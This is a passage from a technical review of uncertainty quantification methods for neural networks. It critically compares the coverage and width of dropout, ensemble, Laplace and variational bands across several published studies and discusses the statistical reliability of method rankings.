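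Zhou and colleagues also train a classifier, but average the distance between its predicted coverage and the target. Random errors in the classifier can therefore produce a gap even when the bands are correct. They split their index into a part for undercoverage and a part for overcoverage. For bands with exactly the right marginal coverage, the true values of the two parts must be equal, so the split adds little information after rescaling. They also measure the share of inputs with too little coverage and how far those inputs fall short, which is more useful here. An average shortfall of five percentage points could mean half of the inputs are ten points short, or a tenth are fifty points short.

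None of these coverage checks detects a band that has the right coverage at every input but is too wide to use. Detecting one requires comparing the band's width with the spread of the outcomes or with the precision that a decision needs. The checks also test only observation bands, unless the true function is available. Improving conditional coverage may also widen the band. In a comparison of calibrated methods on 12 data sets, Braun and colleagues found that the methods designed for conditional coverage had the smallest gaps, and that improving conditional coverage often made the prediction sets larger.

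## What head-to-head comparisons have found

Studies that compare uncertainty methods usually include a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. It consists of several copies of one network, often five or ten, trained separately from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures epistemic uncertainty. Many researchers treat ensembles as the standard that other methods should match, but ten networks take about ten times as long to train as one.

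Results differ widely between studies. Dropout bands with a 95% target covered 36% of test values on one data set and 100% in a crash simulation. Part of the difference comes from which sources of uncertainty the bands included and whether anyone rescaled them.

### Nine regression data sets

*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) was the first large comparison of popular methods by coverage and width. It used nine regression data sets from the benchmark collection that Gal and Ghahramani used, with a target coverage of 95%.

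The dropout interval came from 200 passes per input, with the highest and lowest 2.5% of predictions discarded. The ensemble interval used the same quantiles across 40 trained networks, so it ran nearly from the lowest prediction to the highest. The comparison also included variational inference that learns a normal distribution for every weight, and a less computationally demanding version that does so only in the last layer.

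| Method | Coverage, lowest and highest of nine data sets |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36%, 92% |
| Deep ensemble | 39%, 92% |
| Last-layer variational inference | 86%, 99% |

Averaged over the data sets, coverage exceeded 95% for a Gaussian process and both forms of variational inference. Last-layer variational inference had the narrowest intervals of the three. Kompa and colleagues concluded that dropout and ensembles were overconfident.

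That conclusion depends on whether the intervals included noise, and the dropout and ensemble intervals apparently did not. Kompa and colleagues write each prediction as a function value plus noise and treat coverage as a test of both. But the procedure they describe takes quantiles of the networks' outputs without adding noise. The intervals would then be function bands tested against noisy observations, which is the mismatch described in the first section.

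Correct function bands could have produced the same figures. A correct 95% function band contains about 37% of observations if the standard deviation of the noise is four times that of the network's error, and 92% if it is half that of the error. The variation between data sets may therefore reflect how noisy they are more than how well dropout or the ensemble works.

Kompa and colleagues included linear regression as a baseline, and its coverage was close to 95%, as it should be when the interval includes noise. (The formula in a 2020 version of their paper is for the fitted mean and omits the noise term, but their results suggest that the actual calculation included it.) For variational inference, the intervals came from a variance instead of quantiles. If that variance included noise, the study compared intervals for observations with intervals for the function, and the observation intervals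 had higher coverage because they were wider.

Kompa and colleagues also chose every method's settings by prediction error on validation data, which they reasonably defend as what a practitioner would normally do. However, the dropout rate that gives the most accurate predictions may not give the right spread. The study shows how these methods perform with ordinary tuning and no rescaling, but not how wide each method's intervals would be at 95% coverage.

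### Prediction sets for altered images

The second half of the study covers image classification, where the uncertainty estimate is a set of labels instead of a band. The method adds labels to the set, most probable first, until their total probability reaches 95%. Coverage is how often the set contains the right label, and width is the number of labels in it. The method doesn't need a separate noise term because the network already outputs a distribution over the labels.

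Kompa and colleagues used predictions from networks that Ovadia and colleagues had trained in 2019. They tested them on ordinary photographs and on versions with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. CIFAR-10 has ten labels and ImageNet has a thousand. Each cell gives coverage and the average number of labels:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet | ImageNet, corrupted |
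|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.7%, 1.58 | 88.6%, 2.31 | 96.1%, 13.3 | 85.8%, 87.6 |
| Ensemble | 99.2%, 1.49 | 91.1%, 2.43 | 97.0%, 13.1 | 92.3%, 105.4 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 96.4%, 1.26 | 81.7%, 1.78 | 93.3%, 10.6 | 77.7%, 66.0 |
| Plain network | 96.4%, 1.26 | 82.3%, 1.79 | 95.3%, 11.0 | 85.3%, 80.7 |

The sets grew when the images got worse, but not enough to keep coverage at 95%. On ImageNet, the ensemble's sets became eight times as large, and its coverage was still below 95%. Last-layer variational inference, which had done best on the regression data, was no better than a plain network on CIFAR-10 and had clearly lower coverage on ImageNet.

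On clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the ensemble had higher coverage than dropout with slightly smaller sets. On corrupted images, it had higher coverage but larger sets, so the averages don't show which method is better. Kompa and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line of coverage against width across all methods and counted how often each method lay above it. By this measure, dropout and ensembles both did well on CIFAR-10, and ensembles did best on ImageNet at every strength of corruption. The line is a rough reference because coverage levels off as sets grow.

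### Darcy flow

The noise problem hardly arises for networks that imitate physics simulators. Song and colleagues compared dropout, a Laplace approximation and an ensemble on the same task, and reported coverage and width for each.

The task is Darcy flow, the slow movement of a fluid through a porous material. The input is a field $a(x)$ that gives the permeability at every point of a square, and the output is the pressure $u(x)$ that solves

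$$-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u) = 1,$$

with zero pressure along the edges. The permeability jumps from one value to another across sharp boundaries, and networks tend to make larger errors on discontinuous fields. Song and colleagues trained on 1,000 cases and tested on 100, each on a grid of 85 by 85 points.

A neural operator has three parts. Lifting turns the input at each point into a longer list of features, propagation spreads information across the field through many layers, and recovery turns the final features into the output. In this study, ordinary dropout acts before every linear layer in all three parts. The study's own two methods disturb only the lifted features and require no retraining. Method A switches whole feature channels off at random with probability $r$ and divides the others by $1-r$. Method B multiplies each channel by one plus normal noise with variance $r/(1-r)$, which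 matches the variance of Method A's multipliers.

For every method, the half-width is the standard deviation of the outputs multiplied by a scale factor, which Song and colleagues tuned on held-out data. They do not state a target coverage. Dropout and their own methods used 20 passes, and the bandwidths are on a normalised scale:

| Method | Coverage | Bandwidth | Bandwidth at covered points | Bandwidth at missed points |
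|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 99.0% | 2.34 | 2.35 | 0.93 |
| Laplace | 86.9% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Ensemble | 99.8% | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| Method A | 99.9% | 2.73 | 2.73 | 1.35 |
| Method B | 99.7% | 2.03 | 2.03 | 1.26 |

Dropout's bands missed about six times as many grid points as the ensemble's, even though they were 35% wider. Narrowing them to the ensemble's width could only lower their coverage further.

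In Song and colleagues' table, method A's bands are 58% wider than the ensemble's, with coverage only 0.06 percentage points higher, and method B's are 17% wider with slightly lower coverage. These results contradict their claim that their method compresses the bandwidth significantly better than the ensemble while keeping coverage high. Their claim of tighter bands does hold for method B compared with dropout, and method B also has higher coverage. Method A has higher coverage than dropout but wider bands.

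The Laplace bands are only a third as wide as the dropout bands, but they miss 13% of the points, so the table doesn't show which method is better. Coverage across the five methods ranges from 87% to nearly 100%, which also raises a question about the calibration, because the range should be narrower if Song and colleagues scaled all five to a common target on similar data.

### A rough comparison at equal coverage

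How wide would each band be at 99% coverage? The answer depends on how often very large errors occur, which the table does not show. Two assumptions give an idea of the range. Under the first, the ratio of error to half-width follows a normal distribution. Under the second, its absolute value follows an exponential distribution, which has more very large errors. The width needed for 99% coverage, starting from a coverage of $c$, is the reported width multiplied by

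$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.995)}{\Phi^{-1}\big((1+c)/2\big)} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-c)}.$$

For the Laplace bands, these multipliers are 1.7 and 2.3. The resulting bandwidths are:

| Method | Normal errors | Exponential errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| Laplace | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| Method B | 1.77 | 1.63 |
| Method A | 2.13 | 1.81 |
| Dropout | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Under both assumptions, dropout comes last and the ensemble ranks ahead of methods A and B. The Laplace approximation comes first under one assumption and third under the other. These rankings are estimates from a single point on each trade-off curve, and real errors near the boundaries may be more extreme than either distribution implies. Still, the results don't show that the Laplace bands are worse than the alternatives once rescaled. Song and colleagues could have settled this by scaling the Laplace bands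 to 99% coverage on their held-out cases.

The last two columns of the original table give some information about shape. If errors were always in proportion to the half-widths, apart from independent noise, a miss would be equally likely at any width, and covered and missed points would have the same average bandwidth. For the ensemble they nearly do. With dropout, the bands at missed points were only 40% as wide as those at covered points, so many misses occurred where the band was much too narrow compared with elsewhere. (A constant band would also give equal averages, so the ensemble's result does not by itself prove that its widths are informative.)

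### Why the width ends up in the wrong places

Song and colleagues attribute dropout's wide bands to random masks in the propagation layers, where some channels carry information that the rest of the network needs. When a mask drops one of these channels, the predicted pressure field is wrong in many places, so the spread increases across the whole field, including regions where the full network is accurate. The average of these passes is also biased, as in the one-weight example, so the band has to be wider to cover the true values.

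The experiments support the claim about bias. Higher dropout rates made the predictions more biased and lowered the coverage of the calibrated bands. Running more forward passes did not solve the problem. Increasing them from a few to 1,000 smoothed the band, and increasing them to 10,000 changed almost nothing further.

The earlier formula for dropout on the last hidden layer is also consistent with this explanation, since it gives a wide band wherever the individual contributions to the output are large. For Darcy flow, these contributions may be large in the middle of the square, where the pressure is high, while the largest errors may lie along the boundaries between materials.

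Their explanation for the Laplace approximation applies to the last-layer version, which treats the features as correct and is probably the version they tested. If no combination of the features can reproduce a sharp bend in the pressure, the method does not account for the error at the bend. The band instead widens where the features are unusual compared with the training data, which may be away from the bend. In their example fields, the Laplace band was wide in regions with little error.

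Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, found little benefit from going beyond the last layer on standard regression data. The two findings are compatible if the features matter more for predicting a whole field with sharp boundaries than for predicting a single number. But Song and colleagues support this point mostly with maps of selected cases, and they report no correlation between width and error over the test set.

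Across many dropout rates and numbers of passes, method A was generally more accurate than ordinary dropout, with equal or better coverage and smaller bandwidth, except at rates above 0.9 or with five passes or fewer. It also needed only one scale factor for all settings, whereas dropout needed a new one for each. This is slightly puzzling, because the noise that method A adds has a standard deviation three times as large at a rate of 0.5 as at 0.1. Perhaps one factor works because coverage near 100% barely changes with width.

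### Unfamiliar car shapes

The second test uses simulations of air flowing around cars at 72 km/h. The network predicts the pressure and velocity of the air from the shape of the car. The test set contained 100 of the 889 simulated cars, all with unfamiliar shapes. Song and colleagues compared their methods against dropout and a method that adds random noise to the input.

| Method | Coverage, pressure | Coverage, velocity | Bandwidth, pressure | Bandwidth, velocity |
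|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 56.6% | 94.1% | 57.8 | 1.31 |
| Dropout | 78.7% | 98.5% | 71.2 | 1.68 |
| Method A | 96.1% | 99.1% | 68.2 | 0.86 |
| Method B | 92.5% | 99.0% | 67.2 | 0.97 |

(For method B, the original caption gives the two bandwidths with the labels for pressure and velocity apparently swapped.)

These results are much better evidence for the approach than those for Darcy flow. Method A has higher coverage than dropout for both quantities, with a slightly narrower pressure band and a velocity band half as wide. Its coverage is also higher under the stricter rule that a location counts as covered only if all its channels are, at 95.1% against 77.6% for dropout.

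Some of the difference may come from the predictions rather than the uncertainty bands. Song and colleagues report that dropout's average prediction was biased here too, and that averaging many passes blurred the local turbulence around the car body. Putting each method's band widths around the same prediction would test the bands alone.

This test included neither an ensemble nor a Laplace approximation. One network took about six hours to train, so an ensemble of ten would have taken about 60. Leaving out the ensemble is a serious gap, because on Darcy flow the ensemble had narrower bands than either of the paper's methods.

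### When every network makes the same mistake

The ensemble did well on Darcy flow, but an ensemble for crash simulation had very low coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* compared dropout with this ensemble of ten networks of the same design. Each network predicts how a steel bumper beam deforms over 101 time steps, given the thickness of its two components. The study used 85 simulations for training and five for testing, and measured coverage at a single point on the front of the beam.

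The dropout network learned its dropout rates during training with concrete dropout. The rates started at 0.10 in all 25 dropout layers and ended between 0.08 and 0.14. For both dropout and the Laplace approximation, the bands had a target coverage of about 95% and were not rescaled.

| Measure, averaged over five test runs | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 42% |
| Full width | 14.2 mm | 7.7 mm |
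| Prediction error | 4.5% | 2.9% |

The study calls the dropout bands "well-calibrated", but their 100% coverage is above the target, and the ensemble's bands are narrower. Neither method is better on both coverage and width, and the study doesn't compare their widths at equal coverage. (It gives dropout's average width as 13.75 mm, but the five dropout runs average 14.15 mm.) The ensemble's networks were also more accurate on average, with a mean individual error of 2.9%. Nine of the ten had errors of about 2.5%, little more than half the dropout network's.

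An accurate ensemble can still have low coverage because of errors that its members share. Write the error of network $m$ as

$$\hat f_m(x) - f(x) = B(x) + D_m(x),$$

where $B$ is the error common to all the networks and $D_m$ is particular to one of them. The spread of the outputs depends only on the $D_m$. If these are independent with standard deviation $s$, averaging ten networks reduces their contribution to about $0.32\,s$, while the band extends $2s$ either side. Without a shared error, the band would almost never miss. The ensemble's low coverage therefore means that $B$ was large compared with the differences between networks.

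The five test runs show how unevenly this worked out:

| Run | Thickness of first component | Dropout error | Dropout width | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 2.00 mm | 3.4% | 14.3 mm | 6% | 3.7 mm |
| 16 | 1.70 mm | 3.8% | 14.5 mm | 5% | 2.4 mm |
| 5 | 2.79 mm | 4.9% | 12.6 mm | 67% | 11.1 mm |
| 33 | 2.77 mm | 5.0% | 14.1 mm | 67% | 11.1 mm |
| 83 | 2.62 mm | 5.5% | 15.3 mm | 65% | 10.0 mm |

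On runs 37 and 16, the networks made nearly the same wrong predictions. On the other three runs, most of the width came from one badly trained network, whose average error was 6.7%. If nine networks agree exactly and the tenth differs by $d$, the standard deviation is $0.3\,d$ and the full width of the band is $1.2\,d$. A width of 11.1 mm would then put the tenth network about 9 mm from the others. The study kept this network on the grounds that occasional failures are part of how ensembles work. But with another set of random seeds, the ensemble's coverage might have been near 5% on all five runs, or much higher if two networks had trained badly.

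The three runs with wide ensemble bands all have a first thickness above the study's stated range of 1.4 to 2.6 mm, too. Either that range is wrong or these runs required the networks to extrapolate. The ensemble's bands were about three to four times as wide on these runs as on the other two. Dropout's average error was also higher on them, at 5.1% compared with 3.6%, but its average width was slightly smaller, at 14.0 mm compared with 14.4 mm. The study reports some agreement between dropout's widths and its errors because run 83 had the largest of both, but run 5, which had the narrowest band, had a larger error than two of the other runs.

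Five runs at one point are too few to settle how the two methods compare, but another study had the same problem of shared errors. The ensemble that Gibson and colleagues tested on a sine curve also had very low coverage, apparently because its networks were so alike. Like the sine curve, a beam with two adjustable thicknesses is a smooth problem with few inputs, and the crash study suggests that more varied shapes might make the networks disagree more.

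One way to detect a shared error is to model the errors directly. Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*, fit a Gaussian process to the difference between a trained network's predictions and the simulator's outputs, using the network's internal features as inputs. This correction can respond to an error even if every retrained network would repeat it. On five physics problems with varying shapes, they report calibration competitive with deep ensembles with a fraction of the computation.

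### Training and prediction costs

The costs of the methods fall at different stages. Song and colleagues give these times for Darcy flow on one graphics card:

| Method | Training | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 20 passes | about 10 min | 1 min of predictions |
| Laplace | about 10 min | 1 min to compute the curvature |
| Ensemble | over 100 min | one prediction per network |
| Method A or B, 20 passes | about 10 min | 0.5 min of predictions |

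An ensemble's extra computation comes mostly during training, while dropout needs extra computation for every prediction. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten forward passes per input, half as many as dropout with 20. If the minute in the table covers the 100 test cases and time is proportional to the number of passes, the time the ensemble saves on predictions would offset its longer training after about 18,000 predictions. An engineer searching through many designs might reach that number, but someone running a few hundred predictions would not.

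A last-layer Laplace approximation needs the least computation per prediction. The network already computes the last-layer features, so the band only requires multiplying by a small matrix. Linearising the whole network takes more computation.

Dropout takes little extra computation only if the network already uses it. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues class it with the methods that act during training, and the Laplace approximation with those that can be added to a finished network. In the crash study, adding dropout meant training a new network, which took 2.6 hours on a free graphics card. The ten ensemble networks took about an hour each on a much faster card, so the difference in computation was larger than the difference in hours. The dropout network was also less accurate, with nearly twice the error of a typical ensemble member.

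Storage matters less. Dropout stores only one set of weights, while an ensemble of five networks stores five. A full Laplace approximation stores one set plus the curvature matrix, which can take far more space than the weights.

### Which findings recur

Another physics study gives a third set of results for bands that nobody rescaled. Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, trained networks on 800 simulations of heat conduction, such as the temperature across a circuit board with several chips. Set beside the earlier results, the coverages are:

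| Study | Target | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kompa and colleagues, nine data sets | 95% | 36% to 92% | 39% to 92% |
| Chin, heat conduction | 90% | 18% to 43% | 52% to 72% |
| Crash simulation, five runs | about 95% | 100% | 5% to 67% |

Whether dropout's bands are too narrow or too wide depends on the set-up. In Chin's tests, changing only the dropout rate moved coverage from 18% to 43%. The data contained no noise, so a missing noise term can't explain the low coverage, though it might explain Kompa and colleagues' results. The crash study learned its dropout rates and got bands that were too wide, but its network, data and measurement point were also different, so learning the rates may not be the reason.

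Rescaling largely removes this disagreement about coverage. When Chin calibrated the bands on 200 held-out fields, coverage rose to 89.1%. (Chin attributes the small shortfall to a gap in the conformal guarantee, but the lower limit of the guarantee is the target itself. Chance differences between calibration and test fields are a more likely reason.)

Dropout and the ensemble rank more consistently when their coverages are close. The ensemble had higher coverage and smaller width on Darcy flow and on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the crash study, dropout had higher coverage, but its bands were 85% wider. An exception is the California house prices in Gibson and colleagues' tests, where dropout scored better than the ensemble at similar coverage. An ensemble therefore seems the better choice when the compute needed to train it is acceptable, provided that someone checks whether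 its members differ.

The difference between the ensemble variance and the dropout variance shows only that retraining the network changed its predictions more than dropout did. Chin labels this difference, which is 32% of the total, as aleatoric uncertainty, but a deterministic heat solver has no random noise.

Dropout's interval widths often don't track the size of its errors. This happened in the crash study and on Darcy flow, and Djupskås and colleagues found almost the same width in gaps in the data as among the data points. On the highway traffic data, dropout's intervals had a nearly constant width over most of the range. This problem matters more than low coverage because a scale factor cannot correct it.

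Results for last-layer methods are mixed. On Kompa and colleagues' regression data, last-layer variational inference had the narrowest intervals among the methods that averaged at least 95% coverage, but on corrupted ImageNet photographs it had the lowest coverage of any method tested. The Laplace approximation had narrow bands and low coverage on Darcy flow, while Tailor and colleagues' last-layer regions for animal faces exceeded their target coverage. Few comparisons measure both dropout and Laplace bands at the same coverage, and the Darcy results do not settle whether the Laplace approximation or the ensemble ranks higher.

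## How far a ranking of methods can be trusted

Song and colleagues ranked five methods on 100 simulated Darcy fields, and their table shows no repeated training runs or error bars. Another 100 fields or a second training run would have given somewhat different figures and perhaps a different ranking. The size of the difference depends on the number of independent test cases and on how much each method's results vary from run to run.

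### The error in a coverage estimate

Coverage is a proportion, so with $n$ independent test cases and a true coverage of $c$ its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{n}}.$$

If a method's true coverage is 90%, the standard error of its measured coverage is 3.0 percentage points with 100 test cases and 0.95 with 1,000. With 100 cases, a 95% confidence interval extends about 6 percentage points either side of the measured coverage, so 100 cases are too few to reliably distinguish a method with 90% coverage from one with 85%.

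If two methods each have a standard error of 3.0 points on separate test sets, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.2. Testing both on the same cases usually reduces this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes about tests of language models, but the formula there applies to any average over test cases:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

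where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' results on the same case. With $\rho = 0.5$, the error of the difference falls back to 3.0 points.

Suppose one method covers 900 of 1,000 test values and another covers 880. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference of 2.0 points has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is inconclusive. But if 60 of the missed values are the same for both methods, leaving 40 that only the first misses and 60 that only the second misses, the standard error is 1.0. If the second method misses everything the first misses, plus 20 more, the standard error is 0.4. The two coverage figures are the same in all these cases, so a reader can't calculate the right standard error from a table of coverages.

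The formula also fails when coverage is close to 100%. If a band contains all 100 test values, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a band with a true coverage of 97% would contain all 100 about 5% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Grid points are not independent cases

The Darcy test has 100 fields of 85 by 85 points, or 722,500 grid points. If the points were independent, the standard error at 90% coverage would be 0.04 percentage points. They are not independent, because the network's error changes gradually across a field. A miss at one point therefore makes a miss at the next one likely. Some fields are also harder to predict throughout than others.

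Alegría, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data*, start from a formula by Griffith for the number of independent observations that would give an average the same precision:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{N^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{ij}},$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between points $i$ and $j$. It equals $N$ if the points are independent and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. For coverage, the relevant correlation is between hits and misses. If its average over pairs of different points in a field is $\rho$, the formula becomes $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, which is close to $1/\rho$ on a fine grid. Song and colleagues do not report $\rho$ for the Darcy bands, but a range of values gives the idea:

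| Average correlation | Equivalent independent cases, 100 fields | Standard error at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 722,500 | 0.04 points |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 0.3 points |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 0.7 points |
| 0.2 | 500 | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |

A finer grid would hardly help, because at an average correlation of 0.05 between points, each field counts as about 20 independent cases, whether it has 7,000 points or 700,000.

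A simpler way to get the error bar, without estimating the correlation, is to compute the coverage of each field separately and divide the standard deviation of the 100 values by 10. This is a clustered standard error, which Miller recommends whenever test cases come in related groups. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary standard error. For the Darcy fields, it would be 19 times as large as the ordinary one at a correlation of 0.05.

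Some of the Darcy results are still reliable. The Laplace bands' coverage was 12 points below dropout's, a gap of more than three standard errors even if each field counts as a single case. The gap of 0.06 points between method A and the ensemble is less reliable, because its standard error without pairing would be about 0.1 points with the equivalent of 2,000 independent cases.

Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, avoid the problem by treating a whole field as one case. A field counts as covered if the band contains the solution at 90% or more of its grid points, and the target is to cover 90% of fields. They compare this with an earlier correction that assumes the points are drawn independently, which is not true of a fixed grid. On their Darcy data, the earlier correction made the bands between 1.16 and 2.37 times as wide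 as theirs, and at one grid size it covered about 98% of fields instead of 90%.

### Four sources of variation

The test sample is only one reason why a second experiment would give different figures. Each source needs its own kind of repetition:

| Source | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Test sample | Test cases | Trained network, scale factor |
| Calibration sample | Calibration cases | Trained network |
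| Random seed | Starting weights, order of the data | All data |
| Training sample | Training cases | Test cases |

Measured coverage can vary more with the choice of calibration sample than with the choice of test sample. Stent and Boullé used 500 fields for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and randomly re-split them 3,000 times. The spread of coverage closely matched the theory, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points from calibration and 0.9 from testing, or 1.6 together. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee for the coverage that a single calibration sample produces, instead of the average over many samples. The distinction matters most when the calibration sample is small.

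Sampling error in calibration also affects the width. With normally distributed errors and a 90% target, the scale factor, and therefore the width of the bands, has a standard error of about 9% with 100 calibration points and 3% with 1,000. If one method's bands are 5% narrower after calibration on 100 points, the difference may be due to chance, although calibrating both methods on the same points cancels part of the error.

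Re-splitting takes little computation because one can store the ratios of error to half-width once and shuffle them, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain. But the network stays the same, so re-splitting doesn't measure variation from training. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the data sample, starting weights and choice of settings all markedly affect benchmark results.

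*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) retrained every model in its main comparison once on the same data to isolate the effect of the random seed. For three physical systems, the average coverage error in one-step predictions changed by at most 0.02. But another coverage test gave notably different results for one type of model on one of these systems.

Two runs are too few to measure such variation. A 95% interval for a method's average score extends nine standard deviations either side with two runs, 1.2 with five and 0.3 with 50. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyses a comparison of two training methods for an image model, each run twice. A paired test could not establish that the methods were equivalent (p = 0.28). Both methods used the seeds 42 and 123, but their scores were no more alike with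 the same seed than with different ones, so reusing a seed doesn't necessarily create a useful pair.

### Fifty training sets at each size

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured how much rankings change with the training data. They compared six methods:

- a single network that predicts a mean and a variance
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a deep ensemble
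- SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to snapshots of the weights taken late in training
- variational inference with a normal distribution for every weight
- conformal prediction

The Laplace approximation was not among them. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

They used one synthetic data set and four real ones, with training sizes from 30 to 500 where the data allowed. At each size they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method from scratch on each, and tested it on a fixed test set. The seed changed along with the training set, so the main results combine variation from both but don't include variation from the choice of test sample.

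Their main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. They model the score of method $m$ on training set $i$ as

$$y_{m,i} \sim \mathcal N(\mu_m + \gamma_i,\; \sigma_m^2), \qquad \gamma_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma_\gamma^2), \qquad \mu_m \sim \mathcal N(\mu_0, \tau^2).$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the method's long-run average score and $\sigma_m$ is its own variation between runs. The term $\gamma_i$ is the effect of an easy or difficult training set on all the methods, and it cancels when comparing two of them on the same set. The model is hierarchical because the averages $\mu_m$ share a common distribution, which pulls poorly measured ones towards the overall mean. Fitting it gives the probability that one method's long-run score is better than another's. For dropout against the ensemble, the probabilities that dropout is better are:

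| Data set | 30 points | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.014 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy | 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.94 | 0.019 | – |
| Yacht | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.450 | 0.945 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A study with 50 training points would find dropout better on Energy and the ensemble better on Yacht, but the order on Energy reverses at 200 points. On Concrete, 50 repetitions with 200 points each do not settle which method is better. On the synthetic data, the average scores reported by Zhan and colleagues reverse order between 30 and 50 points, although they write that the averages do not show this early reversal. Dropout scored 0.240 and the ensemble 0.223 at 30 points, compared with 0.192 and 0.206 at 50.

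Coverage varied a good deal too. On the synthetic data with 50 training points, its standard deviation between runs was 0.047 for dropout and 0.169 for SWAG. SWAG's average coverage was 89.3%, almost exactly the 90% target, but a single run could easily have given 75%. Its bands were also nine times as wide as dropout's on average. (The SWAG figures leave out failed runs, which were 12% of the total at this size.)

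The rankings have two weaknesses that more repetitions would not fix. First, the methods had very different coverage. With 50 synthetic points, dropout covered 69% of test values and the ensemble 58%. Neither was near the target, and rescaling both sets of intervals might have changed the order. Second, the single network's predicted variance had collapsed almost to zero, and the ensemble's members presumably had the same fault. If so, the ensemble's coverage was low partly because its intervals left out noise in the data.

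On the Concrete data, conformal prediction covered only 59% with 500 training points, although it should cover at least 90% on average. Over 50 runs, that shortfall is far too large to be chance. Either the procedure had an error or the fixed test set differed systematically from the training data. If the test set differed, the Concrete ranking describes performance under distribution shift.

### The minimum detectable difference

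A probability of 1.000 does not mean that dropout will win the next comparison. It refers to the long-run averages, while a new experiment with one run of each method also includes the variation between runs. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate how large the true difference must be for the better method to come out ahead with probability $\gamma$:

$$\mathrm{MDD} = z_\gamma\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_A-\mu_B \mid \text{data}) + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

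The first term under the root is the remaining uncertainty about the averages, and the other two are the run-to-run variances. They set $\gamma$ to 80%, for which $z_\gamma$ is 0.84. (Their appendix gives 1.28, which belongs to 90%, but their results fit 0.84.)

On the synthetic data with 50 training points, the minimum detectable difference was 0.021 and the observed difference was 0.015. Dividing 0.021 by 0.84 gives a standard deviation of 0.025. The observed difference is therefore 0.6 standard deviations, so a new experiment has about a 72% chance of ranking dropout first. By the paper's calculation, that chance reached 80% only with 200 or more training points.

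"Detectable" is a weak standard here, because it means only that the difference has the right sign, which would happen half the time by chance. Finding a difference of 0.015 with an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power would take roughly 15 runs of each method.

These figures apply to small networks trained on at most 500 points. Variation shrinks with more data, and the standard deviation of dropout's coverage fell to 0.013 at 500 points. The study therefore doesn't show that rankings from large training sets are equally unstable. It also doesn't show how stable a ranking of dropout against the Laplace approximation would be.

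### What a comparison has to report

A study should train each method several times and report every result, or at least the mean, standard deviation and number of runs, so that readers can check the ranking. It should also report whether the training data, the seed or both changed between runs. For an ensemble, each run means training a whole new ensemble, because the spread among its members does not measure how much the ensemble's coverage varies between runs.

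The methods should share training sets, calibration cases and test cases, and the significance test should use the paired differences in their results. Navrátil and colleagues use a paired permutation test for the areas under their trade-off curves. This test randomly swaps the two methods' results within each pair, recalculates the difference many times and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed one. For simulated fields, the swap must move all the points in a field together. If each pair is a test case, the test compares only the two trained networks, so a claim about the methods in general requires pairs of training runs.

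Widths should be compared only after coverage has been matched, using scale factors estimated from data outside the test set. Because the match is never exact, coverage, width and the difference in width should each be reported with an interval. If one method's bands are 6% narrower but the interval for that difference runs from 2% wider to 14% narrower, the study has not shown which method gives narrower bands. Resampling whole fields and whole training runs gives intervals that account for the dependence within each field and run.

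Repeated training can take a lot of computation. At six hours per network, as in the car simulations, 15 runs take 90 hours for a single network and 900 for an ensemble of ten. If that is too much, a study can still report intervals that account for variation from the test and calibration samples, which requires no retraining, and state that the intervals leave out variation from training.
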